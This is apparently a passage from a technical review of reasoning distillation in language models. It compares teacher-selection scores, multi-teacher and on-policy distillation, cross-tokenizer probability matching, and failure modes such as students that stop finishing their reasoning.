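| gpt-oss-20b | 83.4 | 69.5 | 48.4 | 17.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 14.5 |
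| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 68.8 | 52.2 | 22.8 |

QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1-0528 for four of the five students, so the newer version of R1 can't fully explain the Klear-Reasoner result. QwQ's lead was 5.4 points with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and only 0.3 with the 14-billion one, yet Su and colleagues' student, which is between them in size, did far better with R1-0528. The amount of training data may have mattered, but its effect can't be separated from the other differences between these studies.

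Some of the results fit a capacity gap. The small Qwen3 student scored 6.1 points higher with Qwen3-4B-Thinking as its teacher than with R1-0528, while the large one scored slightly lower. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit, because it was the weakest student and did equally well with both. Solution length may also matter. All five students did about 5 points worse with Qwen3's 235-billion-parameter model than with the 30-billion one, and the larger model wrote longer solutions. The tests cut students off at 32,768 tokens, so students that learned to write longer solutions may sometimes have hit the limit before finishing.

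OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were among the worst teachers. Magistral-Small, a model from the French company Mistral, scored 17 points lower than gpt-oss-120b on the tests but was a better teacher for every student. Yang and colleagues suggest that students have more difficulty learning from the reasoning of distant model families. For example, gpt-oss-20b wrote "Check no extra trick" in one solution, and the Qwen2.5-7B student ranked 1,413 other tokens above "trick" when predicting that word.

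Model family is still a poor guide to choosing a teacher. DeepSeek's model also came from another family, yet it was one of the better teachers. The Llama student did better with a small Qwen3 teacher (28.2) than with Nemotron-Super (23.7), which is built on Llama. Panigrahi and colleagues likewise found that their 1-billion-parameter Llama learned more from a Qwen teacher than from any Llama. The problem with gpt-oss may be its clipped style, which a developer can check for by reading a few solutions.

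### Predicting a good teacher before training

Training a student on every candidate teacher's text takes a lot of compute, so both Yang and colleagues and Panigrahi and colleagues propose scores that a developer can calculate before training.

Yang and colleagues' score, the Rank-Surprisal Ratio (RSR), uses two numbers for each token of a solution. Both come from the untrained student. Surprisal is −log of the probability the student gives the token. Rank is the token's place when the developer sorts the vocabulary by probability, so the student's most likely token has rank 1. For a solution x,

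$$\text{RSR}(x) = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\ 100)}{\sum_k -\log p_S(x_k \mid x_{<k})}$$

A lower ratio is better. A token with a probability of 0.95 and rank 1 has a ratio of 1/0.051, or 19.5, and the student has almost nothing to learn from it. A token with a probability of 0.0001 and rank 500 counts as rank 100, so its ratio is 100/9.21, or 10.9, and it is too strange for the student. A token with a probability of 0.10 and rank 2 has a ratio of 2/2.30, or 0.87. It is unlikely enough to teach the student something, but it was already near the top of the student's list.

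The score is a ratio of totals so that tokens the student is already sure of don't dominate it. When the researchers instead computed a ratio for each token and averaged those ratios, the score predicted student results much less accurately.

The rank correlation between RSR and the student's final score averaged 0.86 over the five students, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone, 0.23 for the teacher's own test score, and 0.01 for the teacher's size. This correlation compares only the order of the teachers.

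The correlation of 0.86 is probably somewhat too high. Each correlation is based on only 11 teachers, and the researchers designed the formula partly by looking at these same results. Lowering the cut-off from 100 to 50 also reduced the correlation to 0.70. When they calculated RSR with Qwen3-14B for all the students, instead of with each student itself, the correlation fell only to 0.79. RSR therefore seems to measure mainly how teachable the text is in general, and to a lesser extent how well it suits the particular student.

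GRACE, the score Panigrahi and colleagues published in November 2025, uses gradients. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change to a model's weights that an example calls for. The developer collects four answers from the teacher to each of 512 prompts and calculates the untrained student's gradient for each answer. A random projection shrinks each gradient to 512 numbers, and a correction for length stops short answers from looking worse than they are. The developer then divides the prompts into C groups, normally ten, and calculates

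$$\text{GRACE} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \text{Tr}\left(\hat\Sigma_{-i}^{-1}\, \Sigma_i\right)$$

Here Σᵢ measures how large the gradients in group i are in each direction, and Σ̂₋ᵢ measures how often the gradients in the other groups point in each direction, plus a small constant for stability. The inverse gives a large gradient more weight when it points in a direction that is rare in the other groups, and the trace (Tr) sums over all directions. A lower score is better, and a teacher scores low if its answers require only modest changes to the student and no group of prompts moves the student in a direction that the other groups don't.

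On GSM8K, GRACE's correlation with student accuracy was 0.74 to 0.89 for three students of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Choosing the teacher by GRACE left the 1-billion-parameter Llama only 0.3 points below its accuracy with the best teacher. On the harder MATH problems, the gap for a 3-billion-parameter Llama was 3.9 points, compared with 5.9 when choosing the most accurate teacher. In that setting, however, gradient size alone predicted results just as well as GRACE.

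GRACE can also help set the teacher's sampling temperature. For two Qwen teachers, it gave temperatures of 0.9 and 0.5, while the best settings were 0.8 and 0.4.

As procedures, the two compare like this:

| | RSR | GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs from the student | Token probabilities | Gradients |
| Answers needed per teacher | About 200 | About 2,000 |
| Reported computing time | About 1 GPU-hour for 5,000 long solutions, 8-billion-parameter student | About 10 minutes on one GPU for 2,048 short answers, 1-billion-parameter student |
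| What it can rank | Single solutions or whole teachers | Whole teachers and temperature settings |
| Where its authors tested it | Long reasoning, students of 3 to 14 billion parameters | Short reasoning, students of 1 to 3 billion parameters |

Neither method needs correct answers or the teacher's probabilities, and both use little compute compared with training. One fine-tuning run with Yang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student took about 56 GPU-hours.

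In Yang and colleagues' setting, GRACE had an average correlation of 0.59, well below RSR's 0.86. They then used each score to choose among six teachers, and RSR again did better. But they gave GRACE only 200 solutions per teacher, about a tenth of what Panigrahi and colleagues used. RSR's success in this test is also less impressive because it selected Qwen3-30B-Thinking for all five students. That was the most accurate of the six teachers, so a developer could have made the same choices by accuracy alone.

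There is little evidence outside maths. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the teacher's accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 with the student's, compared with 0.56 for GRACE, so the link between teacher and student scores is not always weak. GRACE still picked a slightly better teacher, but it can go wrong when a teacher's outputs are repetitive, because repeated text is easy to predict and produces small gradients.

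Neither score measures how much the student will gain, or whether the teacher is right where the student is wrong. Developers can reasonably use the scores to choose two or three teachers from those that passed the four-cell test, then train the student briefly on text from each. Both scores were designed for text the teacher wrote, and on-policy distillation has its own conditions.

### Several teachers for the same questions

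Using several teachers avoids having to pick one, but it works badly when they answer the same kind of question in different ways. Suppose two teachers each write half of the training solutions. The hard-label loss is then the average of the losses on each teacher's solutions, and it is minimised by the average of the two teachers' distributions. A student that learned this average perfectly would write half its solutions in each teacher's manner, so its accuracy would be the average of theirs rather than the higher of the two.

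Yang and colleagues' results come close to this. For each of the 5,000 problems they had 33 solutions, three from each teacher, and they compared several ways of choosing among them. The second row below is the average of their 11 single-teacher results:

| Training data | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single teacher, 5,000 solutions | 77.4 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| Average single teacher, 5,000 solutions | 71.5 | 54.3 | 23.0 |
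| Random mixture, 5,000 solutions | 70.2 | 53.9 | 22.1 |
| Mixture with the lowest RSR, 5,000 solutions | 78.6 | 61.4 | 28.5 |
| One solution from every teacher, 55,000 in all | 72.7 | 58.9 | 41.5 |

For all five students, the random mixture did slightly worse than the average single teacher and 6 to 8 points worse than the best one, so variety alone brought no benefit.

Choosing the solution with the lowest RSR for each problem removed the penalty, and for four of the five students this mixture beat the best single teacher by 0.3 to 1.2 points. But QwQ-32B alone supplied 67% of the solutions for Qwen3-14B and 77% for Qwen3-4B. The method also requires 33 solutions for every one it keeps. When the researchers repeated the test with seven teachers, leaving out QwQ, the mixture scored 76.8 with Qwen3-14B and 50.0 with Qwen2.5-7B, below the 77.2 and 52.0 reached by the best single teachers among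 those seven.

Training on all 55,000 solutions helped Llama a great deal. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had seen little reasoning text before and needed more. But Qwen3-14B did worse with 55,000 mixed solutions than with 5,000 from QwQ alone. Yang and colleagues don't report a comparison with 55,000 solutions from the best teacher. Collecting that many from one teacher would be practical, since Guha and colleagues got good results by sampling 16 answers to each question from a single teacher.

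*The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, also found no benefit from mixing teachers. On seven text tests, mixing made almost no difference to a Llama-3.1-8B student, which averaged 41.97% with mixed teachers and 41.81% when trained on one teacher's reasoning. The row labelled "no mixing" shows a higher average, 42.80%, but it repeats the scores of a student trained on answers without any written reasoning, so it is a less fair baseline.

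Besides affecting accuracy, mixing teachers may weaken the transfer of hidden traits to the student, which is another reason to do it. But if a developer cares only about accuracy, mixing several teachers' outputs without selecting among them will probably work less well than using the best teacher's outputs alone.

### Several teachers for different domains

The averaging problem largely disappears if the prompt indicates which teacher to follow. A student can learn to handle maths like one teacher and code like another, because it rarely has to choose between them on the same question. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) uses this by having only the specialist for the prompt's domain score the student's answer.

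*Latent-MOPD* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared this routing with averaging the teachers' probabilities. The student was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's text. The teachers were specialists in maths, code and logic that other developers had trained with RL from the same model lineage. Averaging can dilute the prediction of the one teacher that is right. If the logic specialist gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and the other two each give it 0.1, the average is 0.37.

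Across nine tests, averaging closed 79% of the total gap between the untrained student and the best teacher on each test, and routing closed 90%. The largest difference was on logic puzzles, where routing scored 51.8% and averaging scored 40.7%. But averaging did better on three of the nine tests.

Latent-MOPD trains the student on the specialist's hidden states as well as its token scores. Hidden states are the lists of numbers a model computes internally when making a prediction, and the student learns to match them in its last few layers. Training starts with the hidden states and gradually shifts to the token scores. With the three related specialists, this method closed 105% of the gap, and the student beat the best teacher on five of the nine tests.

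Teachers can still conflict during training even when each prompt goes to the right one. In one experiment, researchers trained the student only on hidden states, in all its layers. When each update used prompts from a single domain, the student's score on a maths test rose from 84.1% to 91.7%. When they mixed domains within each update, the score fell to 9.8% after 30 updates and recovered only to 43.2% by the end of training. The set-up was deliberately harsh, and the result doesn't show that training on token scores alone would cause the same failure.

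A second set of experiments, which Fang and colleagues call cross-family, used three 7-billion-parameter teachers. These are the results for the same student after 62 updates:

| | Logic puzzles (GYM) | Varied reasoning (BBH) | Code (MBPP) | Maths (AIME 2024) | Share of gap closed, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 24.6 | 39.9 | 54.4 | 29.2 | 0% |
| Hidden states only | 23.6 | 35.3 | 53.2 | 25.6 | −5% |
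| Token scores only | 29.2 | 45.8 | 55.4 | 36.5 | 16% |
| Latent-MOPD | 34.1 | 49.5 | 57.9 | 39.4 | 26% |
| Best teacher on each test | 47.6 | 74.3 | 83.7 | 64.4 | 100% |

Latent-MOPD beat both of its components on all six tests. But "cross-family" here means only that the teachers differ from the student in size and later training, since all four models are built on Qwen. The maths teacher, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, is derived from the logic teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

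The three teachers also weren't much like specialists. The code teacher, Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron-7B, was the best of the three on five of the six tests, including logic puzzles and AIME 2024. The published comparison doesn't include the obvious baseline, a student trained on that teacher alone. The experiment is good evidence that hidden states can help, but it can't show that three teachers were better than one.

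The original MOPD recipe, by Ma and colleagues (2026), also stays within one model family. As Fang and colleagues describe it, the developer starts from one fine-tuned model, trains a copy of it for each domain, and then distils those specialists into a single student. The teachers begin with the same weights and vocabulary, which removes much of the mismatch that made gpt-oss a poor teacher for Qwen and Llama students. Success with this recipe is therefore little evidence that combining, for example, a Llama specialist with a Qwen one would work.

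When the specialists share a base model, the developer can first try averaging their weights, which takes less compute than distillation. Fang and colleagues averaged the three related specialists and closed 87% of the gap on six tests without distillation. Training with routed token scores, starting from the original student, closed about 93% on the same tests. Starting from the averaged model instead raised this to 97%, and Latent-MOPD raised it to 103%.

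## Learning from the teacher's text or from its probabilities

A developer's access to the teacher often determines which training signal they can use. If a commercial chatbot returns only text, hard-label distillation is the only option. On-policy distillation requires a teacher that can score text it didn't write, so the developer usually needs the teacher's weights.

### Access and cost

The table shows what each signal requires for one answer of 7,168 tokens, with a vocabulary of 150,000:

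| Signal | What the teacher supplies | Numbers per answer | If the tokenizers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Its own answer | 7,168 | Works unchanged |
| Token scores | The probability of each token the student wrote | 7,168 | Needs the two token sequences aligned |
| Short lists | The probabilities of 16 candidates at each position | 114,688 | Needs a conversion between vocabularies |
| Full lists | The probability of every token at each position | About 1.1 billion | Needs a conversion between vocabularies |

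In on-policy training, Li and colleagues found that scoring only the token the student had sampled worked about as well as comparing the student's top 4, 16 or 64 candidates, even though it takes less compute. Comparing only the student's most likely token was clearly worse. That signal is unstable because a small change in the student can change which token ranks first, whereas sampling covers all the plausible tokens over time.

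Training on only the teacher's most probable tokens also works on fixed text. In *CSD*, Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on the probabilities of a Qwen teacher. Using the teacher's top 16 tokens instead of the full lists cut the time per training step from 7.45 to 3.60 seconds, and the student's average over five tests fell only from 33.8 to 33.3.

Hard labels and on-policy distillation also divide the work differently. With hard labels, the teacher writes every answer one token at a time, but the developer can reuse those answers for any number of students. In on-policy distillation, the student writes each answer token by token, which is the slow step, and the teacher scores the whole answer in one pass. The developer has to repeat both steps throughout training because the student's answers keep changing.

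### Why reverse KL transfers few facts

Tang and Yang's student models learned few new facts under reverse KL and many more under forward KL, whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. Student-written text mainly helped with multi-step calculations. On real tests, on-policy distillation with reverse KL raised maths scores by 6.47 points but didn't improve recall of recent facts.

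A formula in Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, helps explain this. Under reverse KL, the push on the raw score of token j is

$$p_S(j)\,(f_j - \bar f), \qquad f_j = \log\frac{p_T(j)}{p_S(j)}$$

where f̄ is the average of f under the student's probabilities. The factor p_S(j) is why a token the student considers very unlikely gets almost no help. Under forward KL the push is simply p_T(j) − p_S(j).

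Suppose the student gives the correct name a probability of 0.001, the teacher gives it 0.9, and both give the rest to the same wrong name. The push towards the correct name is 0.899 under forward KL and 0.009 under reverse KL, about a hundred times smaller. A student often gives new facts a very low probability, as in this example. This may not be true of new skills, since each step of an unfamiliar method can be fairly likely on its own.

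So a developer who wants to add facts should use the teacher's text or forward KL. For reasoning, the choice between forward and reverse KL may matter less. *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two reach roughly the same performance in practice, though all the models it tested came from the Qwen series.

### The two conditions for on-policy distillation

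In April 2026, Li and colleagues proposed that on-policy distillation works only if the student and teacher have compatible "thinking patterns" and the teacher offers something the student hasn't already learned.

They measure compatibility with the overlap ratio. At each position t in the student's text, S_t^S and S_t^T are the k tokens that the student and the teacher consider most likely:

$$\text{overlap ratio} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{|S_t^{S} \cap S_t^{T}|}{k}\right]$$

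If the student's top four tokens are "so", "thus", "then" and "hence", and the teacher's are "so", "thus", "wait" and "but", they share two of four, so the overlap is 0.5. The researchers normally compared the top 16 tokens (k = 16).

They tested the first condition with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student that had only been pretrained. One teacher was the standard Qwen3-4B, answering without a separate reasoning phase. They made the other by applying RL directly to the pretrained Qwen3-4B. The second teacher scored slightly lower on maths tests, but it overlapped more with the student at the start and produced a better student. The two overlap ratios later converged, but the gap between the students remained.

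The second teacher's advantage may come partly from having been trained on the same problems, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking patterns. The researchers used one collection of problems, DAPO-Math-17K, for both that teacher's RL and the distillation. In a later experiment with the same teacher and student, problems from the teacher's RL training gave better results than other maths problems.

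The evidence for the other condition is stronger. It comes from models descended from DeepSeek's R1, so most of their training is shared. R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B learned from the same R1 text. Other developers then applied RL to the 1.5B model to make JustRL-1.5B and to the 7B model to make Skywork-OR1-Math-7B.

| Student | Teacher | How the teacher differs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Larger | Little or no gain |
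| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | Larger, with further RL | Substantial gain |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Same size, with further RL | Closed over 80% of the gap |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | The student before its RL | Fell back to its pre-RL level |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Larger, without the RL | Fell back to about the same level |

The 80% is a gap recovery rate:

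$$\text{gap recovery rate} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{after}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{teacher}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

A student that rises from 30% to 46% with a teacher at 50% closes 16 of the 20 points between them, a rate of 80%. The rate is misleading when the teacher is weaker than the student. A student that falls from 50% to its teacher's 30% has a rate of 100%, even though it lost 20 points.

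The last two rows show the experiment described earlier, which Li and colleagues call reverse distillation. Neither teacher had the habits that RL had given the student. The loss rewards matching the teacher, so training removed those habits, even with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, which scored slightly higher than the student.

The same pattern appeared in Qwen3, where a 4-billion-parameter teacher helped a 1.7-billion-parameter student much more after the teacher had extra RL on maths.

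Li and colleagues call what the RL-trained teachers offer "new knowledge". In Tang and Yang's terms, it is probably closer to new skill, since RL on maths problems supplies few facts. Li and colleagues also rely on how each teacher was trained to infer that what it offers is new. The four-cell test would check this more directly.

### What changes during a successful run

With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the overlap ratio rose from 72% to above 91%. The tokens on both models' lists held 97% to 99% of each model's probability. Training on those shared tokens alone worked about as well as training on all of the student's top candidates, while training on the others worked much less well. On-policy distillation therefore mostly shifts probability among tokens that are already likely under both models, as the reverse-KL formula suggests.

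With R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, the overlap ratio stagnated from the start. The teacher's scores still tended to be higher for correct answers. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong student answer, its average token score was higher for the correct one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that the teacher's effects on the student at different tokens cancelled out, but they haven't tested this.

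A high overlap ratio at the start doesn't guarantee that the student will improve much. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tested six kinds of teacher on science questions and tool use. It found almost no gain from several that began with an overlap of 85% or more, because they were already so close to the student that it had little left to learn from them. The largest gain came from a teacher with moderate overlap. A developer can learn more from whether the ratio rises in the early steps of a trial run than from its starting value.

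### Training on the teacher's text first

Li and colleagues recommend starting with hard-label distillation when the teacher's and student's thinking patterns differ too much. They had Qwen3-4B write 200,000 answers, fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter student on them, and then switched to on-policy distillation with about 30,000 other prompts. This student began the on-policy stage with a much higher overlap ratio than one that had skipped the fine-tuning, and it stayed ahead.

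The two-stage recipe worked better than on-policy distillation alone, but it also used 200,000 more training examples, which may account for some of the benefit.

An easier adjustment is to match the teacher's prompts. Li and colleagues got better results by replacing their instructions with the wording used in JustRL-1.5B's training. Using the teacher's training problems also helped, but it made the student's answers less varied, so they suggest mixing in other problems.

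### The family offset and the capability shift

Starting with the teacher's text doesn't always solve the problem. Gu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CompassOPD*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on text from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and then began on-policy distillation with that teacher. The student soon stopped improving, whereas a student with a Qwen3 teacher of similar ability kept getting better. (Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 come from the same company but count as separate families, with different vocabularies.)

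A better teacher didn't help either. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 16.7 points higher on average than the 4-billion one, but their students' scores differed by only 0.1 points. Dispositions may transfer more easily than ability, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation transferred a planted preference between model families.

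To find out where the teacher's advantage went, CompassOPD scored the same student text with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model worse at reasoning than the student. On 70% of the text, its scores pushed the student in the same direction as those of the 35-billion-parameter teacher. Much of the teacher's signal evidently came from traits that Qwen3.5 models share rather than from its greater ability.

The researchers separate the two parts by adding and subtracting the weak relative's log-probability. For a piece of text z that the student wrote, with the teacher T, the weak relative R and the student S,

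$$\underbrace{\log p_T(z) - \log p_S(z)}_{\text{ordinary signal}} = \underbrace{\log p_R(z) - \log p_S(z)}_{\text{family offset}} + \underbrace{\log p_T(z) - \log p_R(z)}_{\text{capability shift}}$$

A positive signal makes the text more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. (This is the on-policy token loss with its sign reversed.)

For example, a token might have a log-probability of −1.0 under the student, −2.5 under the weak relative and −1.8 under the teacher. The family offset is −2.5 − (−1.0) = −1.5, and the capability shift is −1.8 − (−2.5) = +0.7. The ordinary signal is their sum, −0.8, so ordinary training makes the token less likely, even though the Qwen3.5 models give it more probability as they get better. The offset outweighs the capability shift, which is the part of the signal the developer wanted.

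CompassOPD removes the offset and trains on the shift. The shift alone has no stopping point, so the method also subtracts half of the change in the student's log-probability since training began:

$$A = \log p_T(z) - \log p_R(z) - 0.5\,\left[\log p_S(z) - \log p_{S,\text{start}}(z)\right]$$

For the example token, the push starts at +0.7 and reaches zero when the student's log-probability has risen by 1.4. In practice, the probabilities of other tokens change too, and all the probabilities must still add up to one.

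These are the average scores on seven maths tests. Each on-policy run started from the student that had trained on the teacher's text:

| Student | Teacher | Original student | After teacher's text | Ordinary on-policy | CompassOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite4.1-3B | Qwen3.5-35B | 12.7 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 30.9 |
| Granite4.1-3B | Qwen3-30B | 12.7 | 24.7 | 28.7 | 31.9 |
| Granite4.1-3B | Ministral-3-14B | 12.7 | 22.7 | 24.1 | 26.6 |
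| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-35B | 26.2 | 28.8 | 34.9 | 37.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-35B | 12.8 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.7 |

CompassOPD beat ordinary on-policy distillation in all five cases, by 1.8 to 5.5 points. But for Granite and OLMo, most of the total improvement came from training on the teacher's text. Qwen3-4B, which was already the strongest student, was the only one that gained more from the teacher's probabilities than from the text.

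Two further tests support the explanation. When the researchers put the offset back in stages, Granite's accuracy fell at every stage. More capable teachers also now produced better students. With the 0.8-billion-parameter relative held fixed, teachers of 2, 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters produced students scoring 26.5, 28.7, 29.5 and 30.9.

The name "family offset" is still too narrow. The weak relative differs from the student in ability as well as family, so subtracting the relative's score also removes some of the relative's mistakes. This could also help a student from the teacher's own family.

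The method needs a weaker model related to the teacher, which some developers don't release. For mixture-of-experts teachers, which use only some of their weights for each token, Gu and colleagues made one by switching off most of the experts. With this substitute, Granite scored 28.8, 2.1 points lower than with the separate small model but 3.4 points higher than with ordinary on-policy distillation.

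### Matching probabilities across tokenizers

CompassOPD still has to compare log-probabilities from models that split text differently, so it lines up stretches of text at points where both models have a token boundary. This is enough for scoring existing text, but matching the models' full lists of probabilities is harder. If the teacher has a single token for "120" and the student writes "1", "2", "0", their lists contain different options, and after the first token the two models are at different places in the text.

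One earlier method sorted the teacher's and student's probabilities and matched them by rank, so the teacher's most probable token might be paired with an unrelated student token. Others compared only the tokens that the vocabularies shared and discarded the probability the teacher had assigned to the rest.

*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) converts the teacher's list into the student's vocabulary by comparing the bytes that each token stands for. The method, BPM, adds each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that the teacher token begins with. Suppose the teacher gives "120" a probability of 0.6, "125" 0.1 and "200" 0.3, and the student has only single-digit tokens. The student's target is then 0.7 for "1" and 0.3 for "2". After the student writes "1" and "2", the target for the next digit is 0.6/0.7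 = 0.86 for "0" and 0.14 for "5". Any probability that can't be assigned to a student token goes into a leftover category.

This conversion is exact when no student token spans several teacher tokens, which was true at more than 99% of positions, but the exceptions can matter. In one pair, the marker that closes the reasoning was one token for the student and three for the teacher. Because no single teacher token contained the whole marker, the simple rule would have taught the student never to finish reasoning. BPM handles such cases by multiplying the teacher's probabilities for the successive pieces.

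CSD, the method from the comparison above, instead builds a list of continuations that both models can express. If the student has a token for "120" and the teacher writes "1", "2", "0", CSD keeps the teacher's "1" and "2" fixed and varies the last digit. This gives ten shared options, "120" to "129". The teacher's probability for each is the product of its three digit probabilities, and CSD groups all other continuations into a leftover category. Options such as "130" would need another teacher calculation, since the teacher has processed "12" but not "13".

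Wang and colleagues tested BPM with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student, which averaged 24.7 on six maths and code tests before training:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Teacher's text | Best earlier probability method | BPM, default loss | BPM, best of three losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.4 | 33.8 | 35.3 | 35.8 | 39.0 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 63.0 | 34.9 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 41.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 65.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 | 33.8 | 38.7 |

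The main results, in the last column, close 34% to 44% of the gap to the teacher using forward KL, which the researchers picked after trying three losses on each pair. With the default loss, BPM's lead over the best alternative was only 0.5 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.0 for MiniMax-M2.7. Forward KL beat reverse KL with all three teachers, by up to 10 points, so the choice between them seems to matter more here than in Sabbaghi and colleagues' same-family experiments.

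With GLM-Z1-9B, training on plain text beat every earlier method that used probabilities. A developer without a good way to convert between the two models' vocabularies may therefore do better with text, even when the teacher's probabilities are available.

An exact conversion can also copy traits of the teacher that are unrelated to ability. Tokenizers differ in how many spaces they put in one token, and in one run BPM taught the student to split indentation the way the teacher does. The student's pass rate on code fell from 49% to 9%. Leaving out the positions where the student's token was only spaces or tabs, about 3.5% of positions in code, prevented the drop.

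CSD's results come from training on fixed text rather than text the student wrote. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 26.2 on five tests at the start and 30.8 after further training on the same text without a teacher. With CSD, it reached 33.8 with a Qwen teacher and 35.8 with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, but only 31.0 with a larger Llama that used the same tokenizer. More than half of the gain with Qwen came from training on the text itself, but an incompatible tokenizer is no longer a reason to rule out a good teacher.

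### Whether students can solve new problems

Li and colleagues' conditions predict how much a student's average score will rise, but they don't show that the student can solve problems it could never solve before. A higher average may only mean that it succeeds more often on problems it could already solve some of the time.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tests this by distilling Qwen3-8B into students of 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. In all 27 combinations of student, training route and maths test, one attempt after training did no better than 32 or 48 attempts before training. But this is a demanding comparison, and a student could fail it even after learning to solve several new problems.

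Comparing many attempts before distillation with many attempts after it is fairer. By that measure, most students changed little, even though they had only been pretrained and briefly fine-tuned, and the teacher had far more training to pass on. The clearest exception was the 4-billion-parameter student on the 2026 AIME. In 48 attempts per problem, it solved 12 of the 30 problems before distillation and 21 afterwards. It may already have been able to solve some of the nine extra problems before distillation, since 48 failures don't rule out a small chance of success.

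In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 1,024 attempts. The distilled students did much better with few attempts, but the undistilled model caught up as the number of attempts grew. The researchers conclude that on-policy distillation helps the student find answers in fewer attempts without raising the limit on what it can do.

That conclusion is too general, since Tang and Yang's students learned to solve branching calculations that they had almost never solved before. In ordinary maths problems, it may seldom be so clear that the teacher has a skill the student lacks.

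On-policy distillation can also remove abilities. In *Solving Without Stopping*, students that reasoned at length began to reason without ever finishing. Within ten training steps, the share of answers in which the 4-billion-parameter student closed its reasoning fell from 62% to 21%. The teacher's probabilities favored stopping when the student stopped at a sensible point. But along a typical answer that ran on, the teacher's probability of stopping never rose above about one in ten million, so nothing pushed the student to finish. The smallest student had rarely stopped at a correct answer before training, and afterward it hardly stopped at all.

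### When the teacher's scores mislead

Stronger teachers can fail to produce better students within a model family too, so the family offset can't fully explain Gu and colleagues' result. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, two RL-trained Qwen3 teachers averaged 50.2 and 65.4 on seven maths tests, but their students, both started from pretrained Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 28.1 and 26.7. The paper's text describes the stronger teacher's student as stuck near 2% on the 2025 AIME, but the results table gives 9.4%, so the failure was milder than the text suggests.

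The researchers propose checking whether the teacher's average token score is higher on the student's correct answers than on its wrong ones. The stronger teacher's average was lower on the correct answers. A bad result is a reason to reject a teacher, but a good result doesn't guarantee success, since Li and colleagues' failing teacher passed essentially the same check.

Averaging the scores over an answer creates another problem, because the student can reduce its penalty by adding filler. If a wrong answer of 100 tokens has a total score of −50, its average is −0.5, but adding 900 filler tokens that score zero improves the average to −0.05. Capping the size of each token's score adds almost no overhead and raised the two students' averages to 28.6 and 28.1.

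Even a good teacher becomes less reliable as the student's answer gets longer. Li and colleagues had the successful kind of teacher take over half-finished answers. Its advantage over the student fell from 37 points after 1,000 student-written tokens to 2 points after 16,000. Training worked best with answers of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, and runs with 10,000 or more became unstable. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, found a similar pattern, with results improving up to 9,000 tokens, levelling off around 16,000 and declining at 39,000. Both teams used students derived from R1, so the best length may differ for other models. Before training on long tasks, a developer should at least test how much better the teacher does than the student when it takes over the student's half-finished answers at different lengths.

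Sabbaghi and colleagues point to a more basic difficulty, which is that the teacher's best next step may not be the student's. Suppose the student has a 50% chance of solving a problem from where it is. The teacher prefers a shortcut that it can finish, but the student would succeed only 20% of the time after taking it. Ordinary distillation still pushes the student towards the shortcut. They prove that such distillation can lower a student's success rate even when the teacher is stronger.

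Their method weights each of the teacher's suggestions by how much it changes the student's chance of success, here −0.3. It estimates these changes from whether the student's own answers are correct, so it needs tasks with checkable answers. It beat the best alternative by 2.4 points on the 2024 AIME, but its results on code were mixed.

Armandpour and colleagues also found that the teacher's guidance was more useful on the student's wrong attempts than on its correct ones, where much of the disagreement between teacher and student was about style. No teacher was best for every task. Using the teacher selectively may matter most when the teacher and student come from different model families. For a 1.5-billion-parameter student in this setting, *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports that ordinary on-policy distillation did worse than RL without a teacher,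 and adding it to RL brought no consistent benefit. RL that used the teacher's preferences selectively did better than either.

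## Keeping the student's range of answers

Training can raise a student's accuracy while narrowing the range of answers it gives. Sampling, filtering, small datasets and the choice of loss function can each cause this narrowing. It matters to anyone who samples many attempts and keeps the best one, and to a developer who plans to use RL afterwards, because RL can only reward answers the student produces.

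### Low-temperature sampling

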